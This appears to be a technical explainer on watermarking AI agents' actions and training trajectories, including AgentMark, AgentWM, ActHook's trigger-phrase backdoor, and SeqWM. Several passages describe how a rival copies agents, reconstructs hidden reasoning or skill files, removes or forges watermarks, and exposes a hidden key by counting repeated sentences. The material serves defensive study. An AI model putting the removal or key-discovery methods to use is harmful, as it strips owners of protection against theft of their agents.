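The researchers ran SynthID-Text on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, so the experiment does not show that a customer can add both marks to a closed model. They also used a version of SynthID-Text that alters the token probabilities, although the paper calls it distribution-preserving. The detection rate may be lower for a version that does not alter them.

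### What the verifier has to have

AgentMark's main weakness is that the verifier needs a log of each step's stated probabilities as well as the action. Suppose the log has lost the list 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, and the owner asks the model again and gets 0.5, 0.25, 0.25. The groups of one, two and three actions now have chances of 0.25, 0 and 0.75. If the keyed number is 0.3, the original wrapper picked the group of two, but the verifier looks in the group of three and reads the wrong bits. Small rounding differences can also change the order of two actions, so AgentMark rounds all probabilities to a fixed precision and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

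The travel company can keep such records for its own agent. But if it suspects a rival of running a copy, it usually has only grey-box visibility and cannot see the copy's stated probabilities. AgentMark is therefore better suited to audits where a company, a customer or a regulator has the full log than to investigations of someone else's product.

### Missing steps and reworded observations

Huang and colleagues tested whether an eight-bit identifier could be recovered from ToolBench logs after they deleted records at random. AgentMark's linear coding survived far more deletions than a scheme that repeated the identifier's bits, and pooling several logs helped further. But the researchers kept only trajectories from which they could recover the identifier when nothing was missing, which left 25 long trajectories for AgentMark and 19 for the repeated bits. Because of this selection, the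 test does not show how often a typical task would yield an identifier.

The test also assumes that a missing record removes only its own equations. If the key depends on the last three actions, as in the OASIS experiments, a missing record also makes the next three steps unreadable, unless each record stores its own context. Without that stored context, if 10 per cent of records were missing at random, the verifier could read only about 66 per cent of the original steps, instead of 90.

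Rewording is more damaging. In another test, a language model reworded the description of the agent's situation at each of 2,326 steps on the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, without changing any facts. The researchers then asked the agent for new probabilities and repeated the draw. The new draw picked the same action as the original at 49 per cent of steps, and the embedded bits matched at only 17 per cent.

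Even the 17 per cent figure is optimistic. Ji and colleagues examined the released code and found that the test used the same key at each step for the original and the reworded text, so it measured only how far the stated probabilities had drifted. In normal use, the wrapper can derive the key from context that includes the observation. Changing one word of the observation would then change every keyed number for that step, and the verifier would recover bits only by chance, even if the log still contained the original probabilities.

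Huang and colleagues argue that an owner could still identify the agent by pooling the steps that survive rewording. The linear coding complicates this because it tolerates missing equations but not wrong ones, and a single wrong parity usually leaves the whole system without a solution. If 17 per cent of steps are right and the verifier does not know which, the chance that eight steps picked at random are all correct is less than one in a million. The owner would need a decoder that tolerates errors, such as one that counts how many equations each of the 256 possible identifiers satisfies and looks for an unusually high count.

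## Whether a model's stated probabilities match its choices

AgentMark's guarantee covers only the probabilities that the model writes down. If the model would have chosen differently without being asked for probabilities, AgentMark can change how the agent behaves even while preserving the written probabilities exactly.

### Two distributions

The stated distribution is the list of probabilities that the model outputs when the wrapper prompts it for them. The actual distribution is how often the model would take each action if the wrapper prompted it only to act, with the same history and settings. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the difference, treat the stated list as an estimate of the agent's hidden distribution, and define preservation relative to that estimate.

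Even someone with full access to a model would struggle to calculate its actual distribution, because many different texts lead to the same action. The travel agent may write about the price, the date or nothing at all before it calls `book`. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines an action's exact probability as a sum over all such texts:

$$P^*(a) = \sum_{u \to a} P(u)$$

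Here $u$ is any text the model might write, and the sum covers every $u$ that the wrapper would carry out as action $a$. There are far too many such texts to list.

Suppose the two distributions differ as follows.

| | Book | Search | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual distribution | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Stated distribution | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| AgentMark's choices, on average | 60% | 30% | 10% |

AgentMark keeps its promise, because the last two rows match. But the agent now books 60 per cent of the time instead of 95, so at least 35 choices in 100 must change. That share is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

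$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.35 + 0.26 + 0.09) = 0.35$$

The mismatch also raises the watermark's apparent capacity. AgentMark can embed an average of 0.85 bits per step using the stated distribution, compared with 0.11 using the actual one. Most of the 0.85 bits would therefore come from randomness that was not in the original agent's choices.

### Agents that never state probabilities

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues tested an agent that picks its next action directly. They ran DeepSeek-Chat three times on 274 ALFWorld tasks and 120 ToolBench tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

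| Benchmark | No stated probabilities | Stated, no watermark | AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 83.1 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 94.5 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| ToolBench | 59.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |

On the familiar household tasks, scores were 6.4 points higher when the model stated its probabilities. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The gaps on the other two sets could easily be due to chance.

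Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for probabilities makes the model deliberate in a more structured way. This is plausible, since the model has to consider every available action before choosing one. They also argue that the stated probabilities reflect the agent's underlying tendencies, because AgentMark does about as well as the unwatermarked agent in the middle column. But both agents draw from stated probabilities, so comparing them cannot show whether the stated distribution differs from the actual one.

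The deliberation theory even weakens their argument. If asking for probabilities improves an agent's decisions, it must change some of them, so the developer is watermarking a different agent, though perhaps a better one.

Another possible cause is how the agents choose actions. Huang and colleagues describe the agent without stated probabilities as "greedy", which normally means that it always takes the most likely option. Such an agent can repeat a failed action until it runs out of steps, whereas a random draw might break the loop. The experiment changed both the request to the model and the method of choosing an action, so it cannot separate their effects. A better control would let the model choose actions directly, without stating probabilities, at the same temperature as the other agents.

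Changing only the form of a question can considerably alter a model's decisions. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, put the same 48 questions to ten models in five equivalent formats. The share of cases in which a model chose to act varied across formats by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. Models that answered more consistently when a question was repeated also varied less between formats. Asking for probabilities may therefore change some models' decisions much more than others'.

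### Equal success with different behaviour

On ToolBench, agents with and without stated probabilities succeeded almost equally often, but that does not mean they behaved alike. Let $V(a)$ be the chance of completing the task after taking action $a$. The success rate is

$$\sum_a P(a)\,V(a)$$

and many different distributions give the same total. Suppose the travel agent completes 90 per cent of tasks after booking, 95 per cent after searching again and 75 per cent after paying. Both the actual and the stated distribution in the example above then give a success rate of 90 per cent. Yet the agent that draws from stated probabilities searches more than seven times as often and pays ten times as often.

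A direct test would put both agents in the same situation many times and compare their actions. The published success rates cannot replace it.

### How stable the stated probabilities are

Huang and colleagues also checked whether a model states similar probabilities when it repeats a task. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

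$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no action in common score 1.

| Benchmark and model | First step | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, DeepSeek-Chat | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| ALFWorld, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Huang and colleagues call the first-step distributions highly consistent. If their figures are in bits, as in the formula, a score of 0.07 could still mean that the most likely action changed between runs. For example, two actions with probabilities of 65 and 35 per cent in one run and 35 and 65 per cent in the next would produce that score. The average could also combine many identical lists with a few very different ones.

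The larger figures for all steps are harder to interpret because the model should state different probabilities once two runs have taken different actions and led to different situations.

A model's stated probabilities can be the same in every run and still not match its choices. For example, it could output a 60 per cent probability of booking every time, yet book 95 per cent of the time when told to act.

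The stated probabilities were much less stable when AgentMark tested reworded observations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure with no upper limit, averaged 3.2 between the original and reworded versions. Roughly, a typical action from one list was at least nine times less likely in the other. The measure rises steeply when one list gives an action almost no chance, so a few extreme cases may explain part of the high average.

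### Comparing what models state with what they choose

The closest independent test comes from marketing research. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used a language model to estimate a demand curve, which shows how the chance of a purchase changes with price. The curve estimated from the model's choices differed markedly from the one estimated from the probabilities it stated for each choice. The paper concludes that stated probabilities cannot simply replace those behind the model's choices.

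The difference may arise because the two requests are for different things. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes the probability that an answer is correct from the probability that a model should output it. If the travel agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that booking is the right next step, and no other action has a better chance, it should book every time, even though it can truthfully write "60 per cent" when asked how promising booking is. A wrapper that samples actions from these stated probabilities would choose other actions, each less likely to be right, 40 per cent of the time.

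Models may also know little about their own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) showed models the exact situations used to measure their behaviour and asked for the probability that they would take a given action. It concludes in its subtitle that what language models say about themselves "is generic".

### Describing a distribution without being able to draw from it

Other researchers gave models a distribution and asked them to make random choices that followed it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) called GPT-4o 200 times for each target distribution at a temperature of 1.

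| Target percentages | Percentages the model produced |
|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 100, 0 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 98, 2, 1 |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The model responded to the instructions, switching from always answering A to always answering B when the researchers swapped the first target to 30% A and 70% B. It also described the targets much more accurately than it sampled from them. Across five tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.03 when the model wrote out the distribution and 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the prompt, when it drew one answer per call. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped.

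Raising the temperature could not have fixed this. For some targets, the logits of the top two tokens differed by more than 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about $14/\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 17$, but the API's maximum was 2.

Newer models have the same problem. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tested models on 448 sampling problems, with 100 calls per problem. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's samples were statistically compatible with the target distribution on 15 per cent of problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6's on 5 per cent. No model exceeded 40 per cent. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that in games where the best strategy is to mix moves at random, models worked out the right mixture but did not play it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 tended to switch from always playing one move to always playing the other as the ideal mixture shifted.

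Post-training seems to cause much of the narrowing. Jang and colleagues compared three small open models with their instruction-tuned versions. The average distance from the targets was about 0.20 for the original models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit, and it gave one digit a probability of 66 per cent, while its base version gave every digit between 5 and 14 per cent. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can make outputs too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

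These experiments are only indirect evidence about agents, because the models in them had to imitate a given distribution, while an agent normally tries to choose well. But the experiments show that a model can state probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and still pick the first option almost every time. An agent that draws from its stated probabilities is therefore likely to act more randomly than one that chooses directly.

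### Techniques that use stated probabilities to change behaviour

Some researchers ask for probabilities because the answers differ from a model's usual behaviour. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to get more varied output from models that had become repetitive. They blame the repetition on training data in which human raters preferred familiar text. A user might ask for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The paper reports that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did.

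The probabilities may contribute little to that gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for a list of answers without probabilities. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 87 per cent of the possible answers to a set of simple questions when it also stated probabilities, and 93 per cent when it did not. Writing a list seems to bring out options that a model would rarely choose on its own. That is useful for jokes, but AgentMark's wrapper also asks for a full list and then acts on one entry, so the agent may take an action that the model would rarely choose.

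Verbalized rejection sampling tries to correct a model's random choices. Suppose the target is 70 per cent heads. Code flips a fair coin and shows the result to the model, which decides whether to accept it. The model should accept every head and about 43 per cent of tails, and the code flips again after each rejection. The accepted results contain heads and tails in the ratio 1 to 0.43, or 70 to 30.

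*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 101 target probabilities with 100 samples each. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average error fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. Even a perfect random number generator would have an error of about 3 points, because 100 samples rarely match the target exactly.

The prompt's phrasing mattered almost as much. When the prompt gave the probabilities of both sides of the coin instead of one, the same model's error in ordinary sampling fell from 25 to 12 points. No single phrasing worked best for all four models tested, so a developer cannot expect one prompt for stated probabilities to suit every model.

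A wrapper can draw from a list with its own random numbers, so it does not need rejection sampling. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can also draw from a list when the prompt supplies the random number, since only arithmetic remains. Neither approach corrects a list that misrepresents what the agent would have done.

### Estimating the actual distribution by repeated calls

A developer can estimate the actual distribution without asking the model about itself. The wrapper sends the same request many times, holds back the tool calls and counts how often each action appears. To estimate a probability $p$ to within a margin $e$ at 95 per cent confidence, it needs about

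$$N = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

calls. For a probability near 0.5 and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 385. A margin of 1 point takes about 9,600, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of calls.

At 385 calls per decision, an agent run with 100 decisions would need 38,500 calls. If each prompt has 10,000 tokens, a single decision takes nearly 4 million input tokens, although caching can lower the price. More certain choices need fewer calls, with a probability near 0.95 taking about 73 for the same margin. But that margin is of little use for rare actions. If the agent would make a wrong payment once in 1,000 times, 385 calls would include no wrong payment about two times in three.

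Long lists of options make the problem worse. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked models to state probabilities for 300 American airports as travel destinations. With 385 calls, each airport would appear only about 1.3 times on average.

Token probabilities, where an API still offers them, are only a partial substitute. A model that reasons first has often settled on an action by the time it names the tool. Gu and colleagues point out that the probabilities at that point depend on the reasoning the model has just written. They do not measure how often different reasoning would have led to a different action.

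A single ordinary call to the model already draws one action from its actual distribution, so the developer doesn't need to estimate that distribution to keep the agent's behavior natural. Bahri and Wieting's method chooses among such samples, so it preserves the actual distribution on average without an estimate. AgentMark has more room for a watermark because it uses the model's stated distribution, but this may change how the agent behaves.

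Repeated calls are more practical as an occasional test. The travel company could make 385 calls in each of 20 typical situations, or 7,700 in total, and compare the results with the stated probabilities. A cheaper check would add one direct call at each of several thousand ordinary steps. Across the steps where the model states a probability of about 60 per cent for booking, it should choose booking in about 60 per cent of the direct calls. This tests the probabilities only on average, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

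*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes newer systems called "decision models", which take a situation and a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer in a single request. A wrapper could sample an answer from these probabilities without a special prompt. But the probabilities would come from the decision model, so they would not describe the choices of the model that runs the agent. One of the systems tested, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, was also as sensitive to the order of the answers as ordinary language models.

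### Poor actions drawn from stated odds

The greatest practical risk comes from actions that a model lists but would hardly ever take. In the AgentMark paper's example, the user asks for a ticket and the wrapper randomly selects check-in, which the model had given a probability of 12 per cent. A capable model simply told to act would probably not check in for a flight the user had not yet booked.

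Small errors in these probabilities add up over many steps. Suppose a model states a 1 per cent chance of a harmful action at every step, but would actually take it once in 10,000 steps. Over 100 steps, an agent that draws from the stated probabilities has a 63 per cent chance of taking the action at least once, compared with 1 per cent for an agent that chooses directly.

In AgentMark's benchmarks, DeepSeek-Chat agents did at least as well when they drew their actions from stated probabilities. But mistakes in household simulations are easy to recover from. An agent that opens the wrong cupboard loses a step and can try another, whereas a payment may be impossible to reverse.

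The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are more concerning. On the familiar ALFWorld tasks, at the steps where AgentMark embedded bits, Gemini's stated distributions had an average entropy of 2.7 to 3.8 bits, depending on the task type, which is as uncertain as an even choice among 6 to 14 actions. Gemini completed 70.6 per cent of these tasks without the watermark and 67.8 per cent with it, well below DeepSeek's results. Huang and colleagues did not test a Gemini agent that acts directly, so the low scores could reflect a weaker model, the random choice of poor actions, or both.

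A developer can reduce the risk by removing unlikely actions before the draw. If the wrapper drops every action below 15 per cent, it removes paying, which had 10 per cent, so the agent cannot pay at that step. Booking rises from 60 to 67 per cent and searching from 30 to 33 per cent. AgentMark's capacity falls from 0.85 to 0.67 bits, and the verifier must apply the same cut-off. The cut-off does not help if the model overstates a bad action's probability enough to clear the threshold.

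## AgentWM: marking agents whose reasoning is hidden from users

AgentMark's verifier needs stated probabilities, which a developer investigating a rival's product cannot obtain. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed AgentWM, a watermark that relies only on actions outsiders can usually see. It hides the mark in an agent's preferences among tools that do the same job.

### What 29 platforms show their users

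Wang and colleagues classified 29 commercial agent platforms and frameworks by what each one shows by default, without extra monitoring software.

| Visibility | What users see | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The full record, including the model's reasoning | 3 | LangGraph, Langfuse, PydanticAI |
| Grey-box | Actions, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning | 24 | Coze, Dify, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n |
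| Black-box | The final output and little else | 2 | Devin, Workday Illuminate |

Grey-box platforms make up 82.8 per cent of the total, which counts products, not users. These platforms list tool calls because customers pay for them and need them for debugging. They hide the reasoning because, like the model providers, they don't want competitors to train on it. Some of them, such as CrewAI and Semantic Kernel, are frameworks that developers run themselves, so those developers can add logging that shows more.

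Grey-box platforms hide both the agent's reasoning and its tools' results. They also often summarise or filter the arguments of tool calls, which makes those arguments unreliable evidence. For the Lisbon booking, an outsider might see only "search, search, book, pay" and the final message. This rules out token watermarks in the reasoning and any mark whose key depends on the tools' results.

### Copying an agent from its visible actions

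Hiding the reasoning does not prevent copying. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to create a capable agent to copy. Acting as the attacker, they sent it queries, collected its actions and answers, and had another language model fill in the missing reasoning. They then fine-tuned a fresh Qwen3-4B on the completed records. The original agent had a pass rate of 0.687, the copy 0.652 and the base model 0.418, so copying closed 87 per cent of the gap between the base model and the original.

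The conditions favoured the attacker, who started from the same base model as the original agent and used the queries from its training data. One language model simulated the tools, and another graded the answers. Copying also worked when the attacker started from a different base model. A Qwen3-4B copy of an agent built on Ministral-8B scored 0.661, compared with 0.702 for the original. The original agents all ran on small models, and a copy of this size would probably fall much further behind an agent that runs on Claude Fable 5.2.

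Attackers can also reconstruct reasoning that a commercial API hides. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning for answers from GPT-5.4 mini. A Qwen model trained on the answers alone scored 27.6 per cent on JEEBench, a set of difficult science and mathematics problems. Adding the synthetic reasoning to the training data raised the score to 43.7 per cent.

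### Finding equivalent actions

AgentWM first needs sets of actions that achieve the same result. Wang and colleagues define five types and found 101 sets.

| Type of equivalence | Example | Sets found |
|---|---|---|
| Different vendors | Sending an email through Outlook or Gmail | 38 |
| Different names for one service | Version 1 or version 2 of a tool | 22 |
| An optional extra step | Booking a flight, with or without fetching the confirmation | 15 |
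| Coarser or finer inputs | One written instruction, or separate fields for recipient and text | 13 |
| One step or several | Moving a file, or copying it and deleting the original | 13 |

The researchers started with a library of 3,673 tools. Software compared the tools' descriptions and kept similar pairs, and a language model picked about 207 candidate sets. The researchers then used a second language model and test runs in a simulated environment to remove sets whose tools behaved differently from one another. They checked 50 of the remaining sets by hand and found no errors.

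### An example with two flight-search tools

Each set provides one possible mark, which favours one of the equivalent actions. Suppose the travel company's agent uses SkyFind for 70 per cent of its flight searches and FareScan for 30 per cent, and the mark favours FareScan. If $p$ is the favoured action's usual share, the mark raises it to

$$\hat p = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{p\,e^{\delta} + 1 - p}$$

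Here δ is the strength of the mark. With a δ of 2, FareScan's share rises from 30 to 76 per cent.

Every customer has a secret random identifier with one bit for each mark, and a 1 switches that mark on. The company switches on between 5 and 20 marks per customer, which allows about 343 billion combinations of the 39 marks available for data tools. A customer with the FareScan mark switched on sees FareScan in 76 per cent of searches, compared with 30 per cent for other customers.

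AgentWM makes the change after the agent has finished. It scans the list of actions, draws a new name for each flight search using the shifted probabilities, and returns the edited list with the original answer. The edited list may therefore show FareScan for a search that the agent ran on SkyFind.

If a rival trains a model on these logs, the model should learn the shifted preference. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it a private set of queries, counts its choices and measures their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the marked distribution. A copy that uses FareScan 72 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.0015 from the 76 per cent target, while an unmarked agent at 30 per cent has a divergence of 0.16. A low enough divergence counts as a match, and Wang and colleagues recommend requiring three matches before calling a model a copy. The combination of matched marks then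 points to the customer whose logs the rival used.

### Detection and tracing

Wang and colleagues tested AgentWM on social, business and data tools. For each domain, they trained 12 copies on marked logs and 12 innocent models on unmarked data. With suitable thresholds, the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of copies caught, was close to its maximum of 1. But they tried 25 combinations of thresholds, and the best combination will tend to score higher on these models than on new ones. With only 12 innocent models per domain, even a test with no false alarms could rule out only false alarm rates above about 22 per cent.

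Tracing also worked well. The right customer was a closer match than any of 50,000 other simulated customers for 92 per cent of copies with data tools, 94 per cent of those with business tools and 81 per cent of those with social tools.

Each of those copies was trained on one customer's logs, but a rival could open several accounts and combine their logs. If half of the training data came from an account with the FareScan mark and half from one without it, the copy would learn to use FareScan about 53 per cent of the time. Its divergence from the target would be 0.04, which is too high to count as a match under the stricter thresholds that the researchers tried, but the copy would still learn any marks active in both accounts.

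### Quality, speed and removal

The watermark cannot worsen the answer a customer receives, because AgentWM edits the log after the agent has written the answer. It adds a delay of 9.6 seconds over 1,000 queries, or 0.28 per cent of the response time. A language model graded the action sequences at 0.727 without the watermark, 0.712 with a δ of 2 and 0.671 with a δ of 5.

Wang and colleagues also simulated attackers who tried to remove the watermark from the logs before training. Attackers who didn't know the method deleted, rephrased or replaced parts of the logs, but their F1 score for editing the marked parts stayed below 0.02. Attackers who knew all five types of equivalence reached 0.235, but their edits lowered the grade for the action sequences from 0.877 to 0.514.

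These scores show that the marks are hard to locate, but not whether an owner could still detect the watermark in a model trained on the edited logs. A rival may not need to locate the marks to remove them. In *BiasBusters* (2025), Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues propose making agents fairer to competing tool vendors by selecting the tools that can do the job, then choosing among them at random with equal chances. A copy that did this would use FareScan for half of its searches, whatever it had learned in training. A rival with access to only one flight-search tool would also erase that mark, even without intending to.

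### Innocent agents with the same preferences

Agent Guide changes its favourites every round, but AgentWM's stay the same, so an innocent agent that happens to use FareScan for about three-quarters of its searches will match AgentWM's mark every time the owner tests it.

Such matches are likely because language models have strong preferences among equivalent tools. Blankenstein and colleagues gave seven models 1,000 queries that any of five tools could answer. On average, 25 to 37 per cent of a model's choices would have had to change for it to use the tools equally. Five of the seven models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, mostly favoured the same tools. If a mark favours one of these tools, many unrelated agents may match it.

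Requiring three matches helps only if false matches are rare. The owner checks a suspect against every mark in the domain, so data tools require 39 tests. If each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false match, an innocent agent will produce three or more matches 31 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, this falls to 0.7 per cent. Shared preferences could make several false matches occur together.

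The experiments barely test this risk, because all the innocent models learned from the same unmarked data. An agent built on GPT or Claude would have its own preferences. Before accusing anyone, the travel company should run the test on several unrelated agents and drop any mark that they often match.

### Adding the watermark around a closed model

In the paper, the provider fine-tunes an open model, but AgentWM doesn't use access to the model's weights. It needs the finished list of actions, the sets of equivalents, the customer's identifier and the usual frequency of each action, which a developer can calculate from old logs. So the travel company could add the watermark in its wrapper, even with a closed model.

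Editing the log after the run is the simplest option, but it gives customers a false record. Platforms show these logs partly for billing, so a customer could pay for a FareScan search that never happened. Customers could also notice the edit if the log contradicts the agent's answer, for example if the agent recommends a low-cost flight and FareScan doesn't cover low-cost airlines.

The wrapper could instead make the swap before the tool runs, which keeps the log accurate. It should not rewrite the model's tool call in the conversation history, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict such edits. It could avoid this by offering the model a single tool, `search_flights`, and choosing the vendor itself. Some companies already route calls this way. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (Chu, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) describes gateways that choose among search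 providers after the model has decided to search the web. For the watermark to work, the customer's log would have to name the chosen vendor.

When a developer rents its model, much of its agent's value lies in instructions and code, which a rival can imitate without training a model. In *Daydreaming*, Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed an agent's hidden skill files (instructions, data and small programs) by giving the agent ordinary-looking tasks. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (2026) used a stronger agent's successful runs to rewrite the skill files of a weaker one without changing its model. AgentWM's watermark may not survive this kind of copying, because it relies on a copied model learning how often each tool appears. Written instructions might never mention FareScan, or might tell the agent to use it every time.

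### When equivalent tools are not equivalent

If the wrapper swaps tools before they run, any difference between them affects the customer. Chu and colleagues sent 200 questions to three web-search providers, Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo, and found that they differed in cost, speed, reliability and the quality of the resulting answers. No provider was best for every question, and choosing the best one each time would have cut costs by 37.5 per cent and raised answer quality by 11.8 per cent compared with the best single provider. A wrapper that follows a secret preference regardless of the question loses some of that gain.

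Flight-search tools can differ even more. Amadeus states that its Self-Service tools return no data on American Airlines, Delta, British Airways or low-cost carriers. If the wrapper sent the Lisbon search to Amadeus, the agent might miss the only flight under 200 euros and tell the customer that none exists. According to Expedia Group's *Flight Carrier Restrictions*, a search can return a success code but no flights because the airlines that fly the route restrict their data.

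Prices may also depend on earlier use. Duffel's *What is Excess Search* explains that the company charges half a US cent for each search beyond 1,500 per booking. A mark that moved 15,000 extra searches to Duffel after the free allowance ran out would cost 75 dollars.

Side effects are harder to check. Gmail and Outlook both deliver an email, but they leave the sent copy in different accounts. Moving a file by copying it and deleting the original leaves two files if the deletion fails. Wang and colleagues treat the European and US versions of a tool as different names for the same service, but a company with rules about where its data may go could not swap them freely. Their test runs would not reveal most of these problems, because a language model simulated the tools' results.

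A developer can limit the damage by swapping only when two options are nearly tied. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* for systems that choose which of several agents should handle a task. Their code scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on how well its description fits the task, how fast it responds and how busy it is. At the default settings, the code may swap the top two if their scores differ by less than $(1-s)^2$, where $s$ is the top score. If the best candidate scores 0.7, the second must score above 0.61. Even when the method used every available swap, the system completed at least 99.2 per cent as many tasks as without the watermark.

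This rule would catch a slow or overloaded flight-search tool, but could miss one that lacks low-cost airlines, because its description may be almost identical to that of a tool that includes them. The verifier must also recalculate the scores, so the developer has to record each tool's speed and workload at the time of the choice.

### ActHook: planting actions in training data

*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents ActHook, which protects recorded trajectories that a company publishes or licenses for training. The owner picks some of the trajectories and adds a secret key sentence to the user's prompt and a harmless extra action to each. A model trained on the data learns to take that action when it sees the sentence.

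In a software dataset, for example, the owner can pick trajectories in which the agent creates a file and insert a command that checks whether the file exists. The owner then adds the key, "It is a thorny Issue.", to the prompts. Marking 5 per cent of the trajectories was enough in the main experiments. Meng and colleagues explain that a model is most uncertain at the start of an action, so it learns an extra action more easily than a change in wording within an action.

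To test a suspected model, the owner gives it the same tasks with and without the key and compares how often the extra action appears. Let $q_k$ be the rate with the key and $q_c$ the rate without it. For a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and a miss rate of 5 per cent, the paper's formula gives the number of runs needed as

$$n = \frac{\left(2.33\sqrt{q_c(1-q_c)} + 1.645\sqrt{q_k(1-q_k)}\right)^2}{(q_k-q_c)^2}$$

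If the key raises the rate from 5 to 50 per cent, about 9 runs are enough. The owner can also try an unrelated phrase, such as "OK!", to check whether any added text has the same effect.

This before-and-after comparison avoids AgentWM's problem with shared preferences. An innocent agent may check every file it creates, but reading the key should not make it do so more often.

The table shows how often the test detected a marked 7-billion-parameter model from eight runs of a single prompt, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. A standalone action, such as checking a software version, can appear anywhere, while a contextual action, such as checking a new file, must follow a particular step.

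| Training data | Standalone action | Contextual action |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97% | 73% |
| Web search | 95% | 39% |
| Software | 41% | 62% |

More prompts strengthen the test. The marks had little effect on performance. The model solved 13.0 per cent of software tasks without a mark and 12.3 or 12.7 per cent with one. The method also works under grey-box visibility. Detection barely changed when a language model replaced each action with a one-sentence summary.

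Most attempts to remove the watermark failed, though paraphrasing the software trajectories cut the AUROC for the contextual mark from 0.942 to 0.560. The key may be easier to attack. Meng and colleagues failed to find it by measuring how natural each prompt seemed or by grouping similar prompts. But the software dataset had 2,000 trajectories, so about 100 prompts contained exactly the same sentence. Counting repeated sentences would probably expose the key, and the thief could delete it before training.

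An owner can use ActHook without access to the model that produced the trajectories. The software trajectories came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, and the researchers added the marks afterwards. The travel company could mark a dataset of its own bookings in the same way before licensing it. But ActHook would not protect the company's live service, because a rival who queries the agent to copy it would write their own prompts and have no reason to include the key.

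## Watermarks for logs that are cut, rewritten or forged

To check a decision watermark, an owner needs a log of the agent's decisions, which someone else may hold. Suppose the travel company licenses its booking agent to a reseller, which sells it under a new name and stores every log to bill customers by use. If a customer complains about a wrong booking, the reseller can edit the log before anyone examines it.

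Gao and colleagues designed their watermark, TRACE, for this situation. They distinguish deletion, where the reseller drops records, from rewriting, where it rewords records or renames tools. Rahaman and colleagues added forgery. For example, a marketplace that has seen many of the travel company's logs could write a false one with the company's watermark, then blame the company for a purchase its agent never made.

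### SeqWM: favourites that depend on recent actions

Agent Guide chooses its favoured actions by step number, so one missing record misaligns every later step. SeqWM, which An and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the agent's last few actions instead. If the travel agent has just searched twice and then booked, the secret key gives the same favoured actions for the next step wherever that sequence occurs in the log.

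The wrapper first gets the model's stated probabilities. It then hashes the last three actions with the key eight times, adding a different number each time, and each hash (An and colleagues call it a channel) picks a few favourites. An action's score $s(b)$ is the number of channels that favour it. The wrapper tilts the probabilities towards high scores:

$$p'(b) = \frac{p(b)\,e^{\gamma s(b)/8}}{\sum_{i} p(i)\,e^{\gamma s(i)/8}}$$

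Suppose the tools book, search and pay have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and one channel favours book, five favour search and two favour pay. A strength γ of 2 then changes the probabilities to 32, 52 and 16 per cent.

A developer needs stated probabilities and control of the random draw to embed SeqWM's watermark, and can get both with a closed model. To check the watermark, the developer needs the key, the actions in order and the options available at each step, but not the stated probabilities, which AgentMark's verifier requires.

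### What one missing record does

SeqWM's detector moves through the log, recomputes the favourites from each run of three actions and counts how many channels favoured the next action. The table shows a log that has lost its third record. For brevity, the favourites in this example depend on only one previous action.

| Original step | Action | Key based on step number | Key based on previous action |
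|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Correct favourites | No previous action |
| 2 | Search | Correct favourites | Correct favourites |
| 3 | Book | Missing | Missing |
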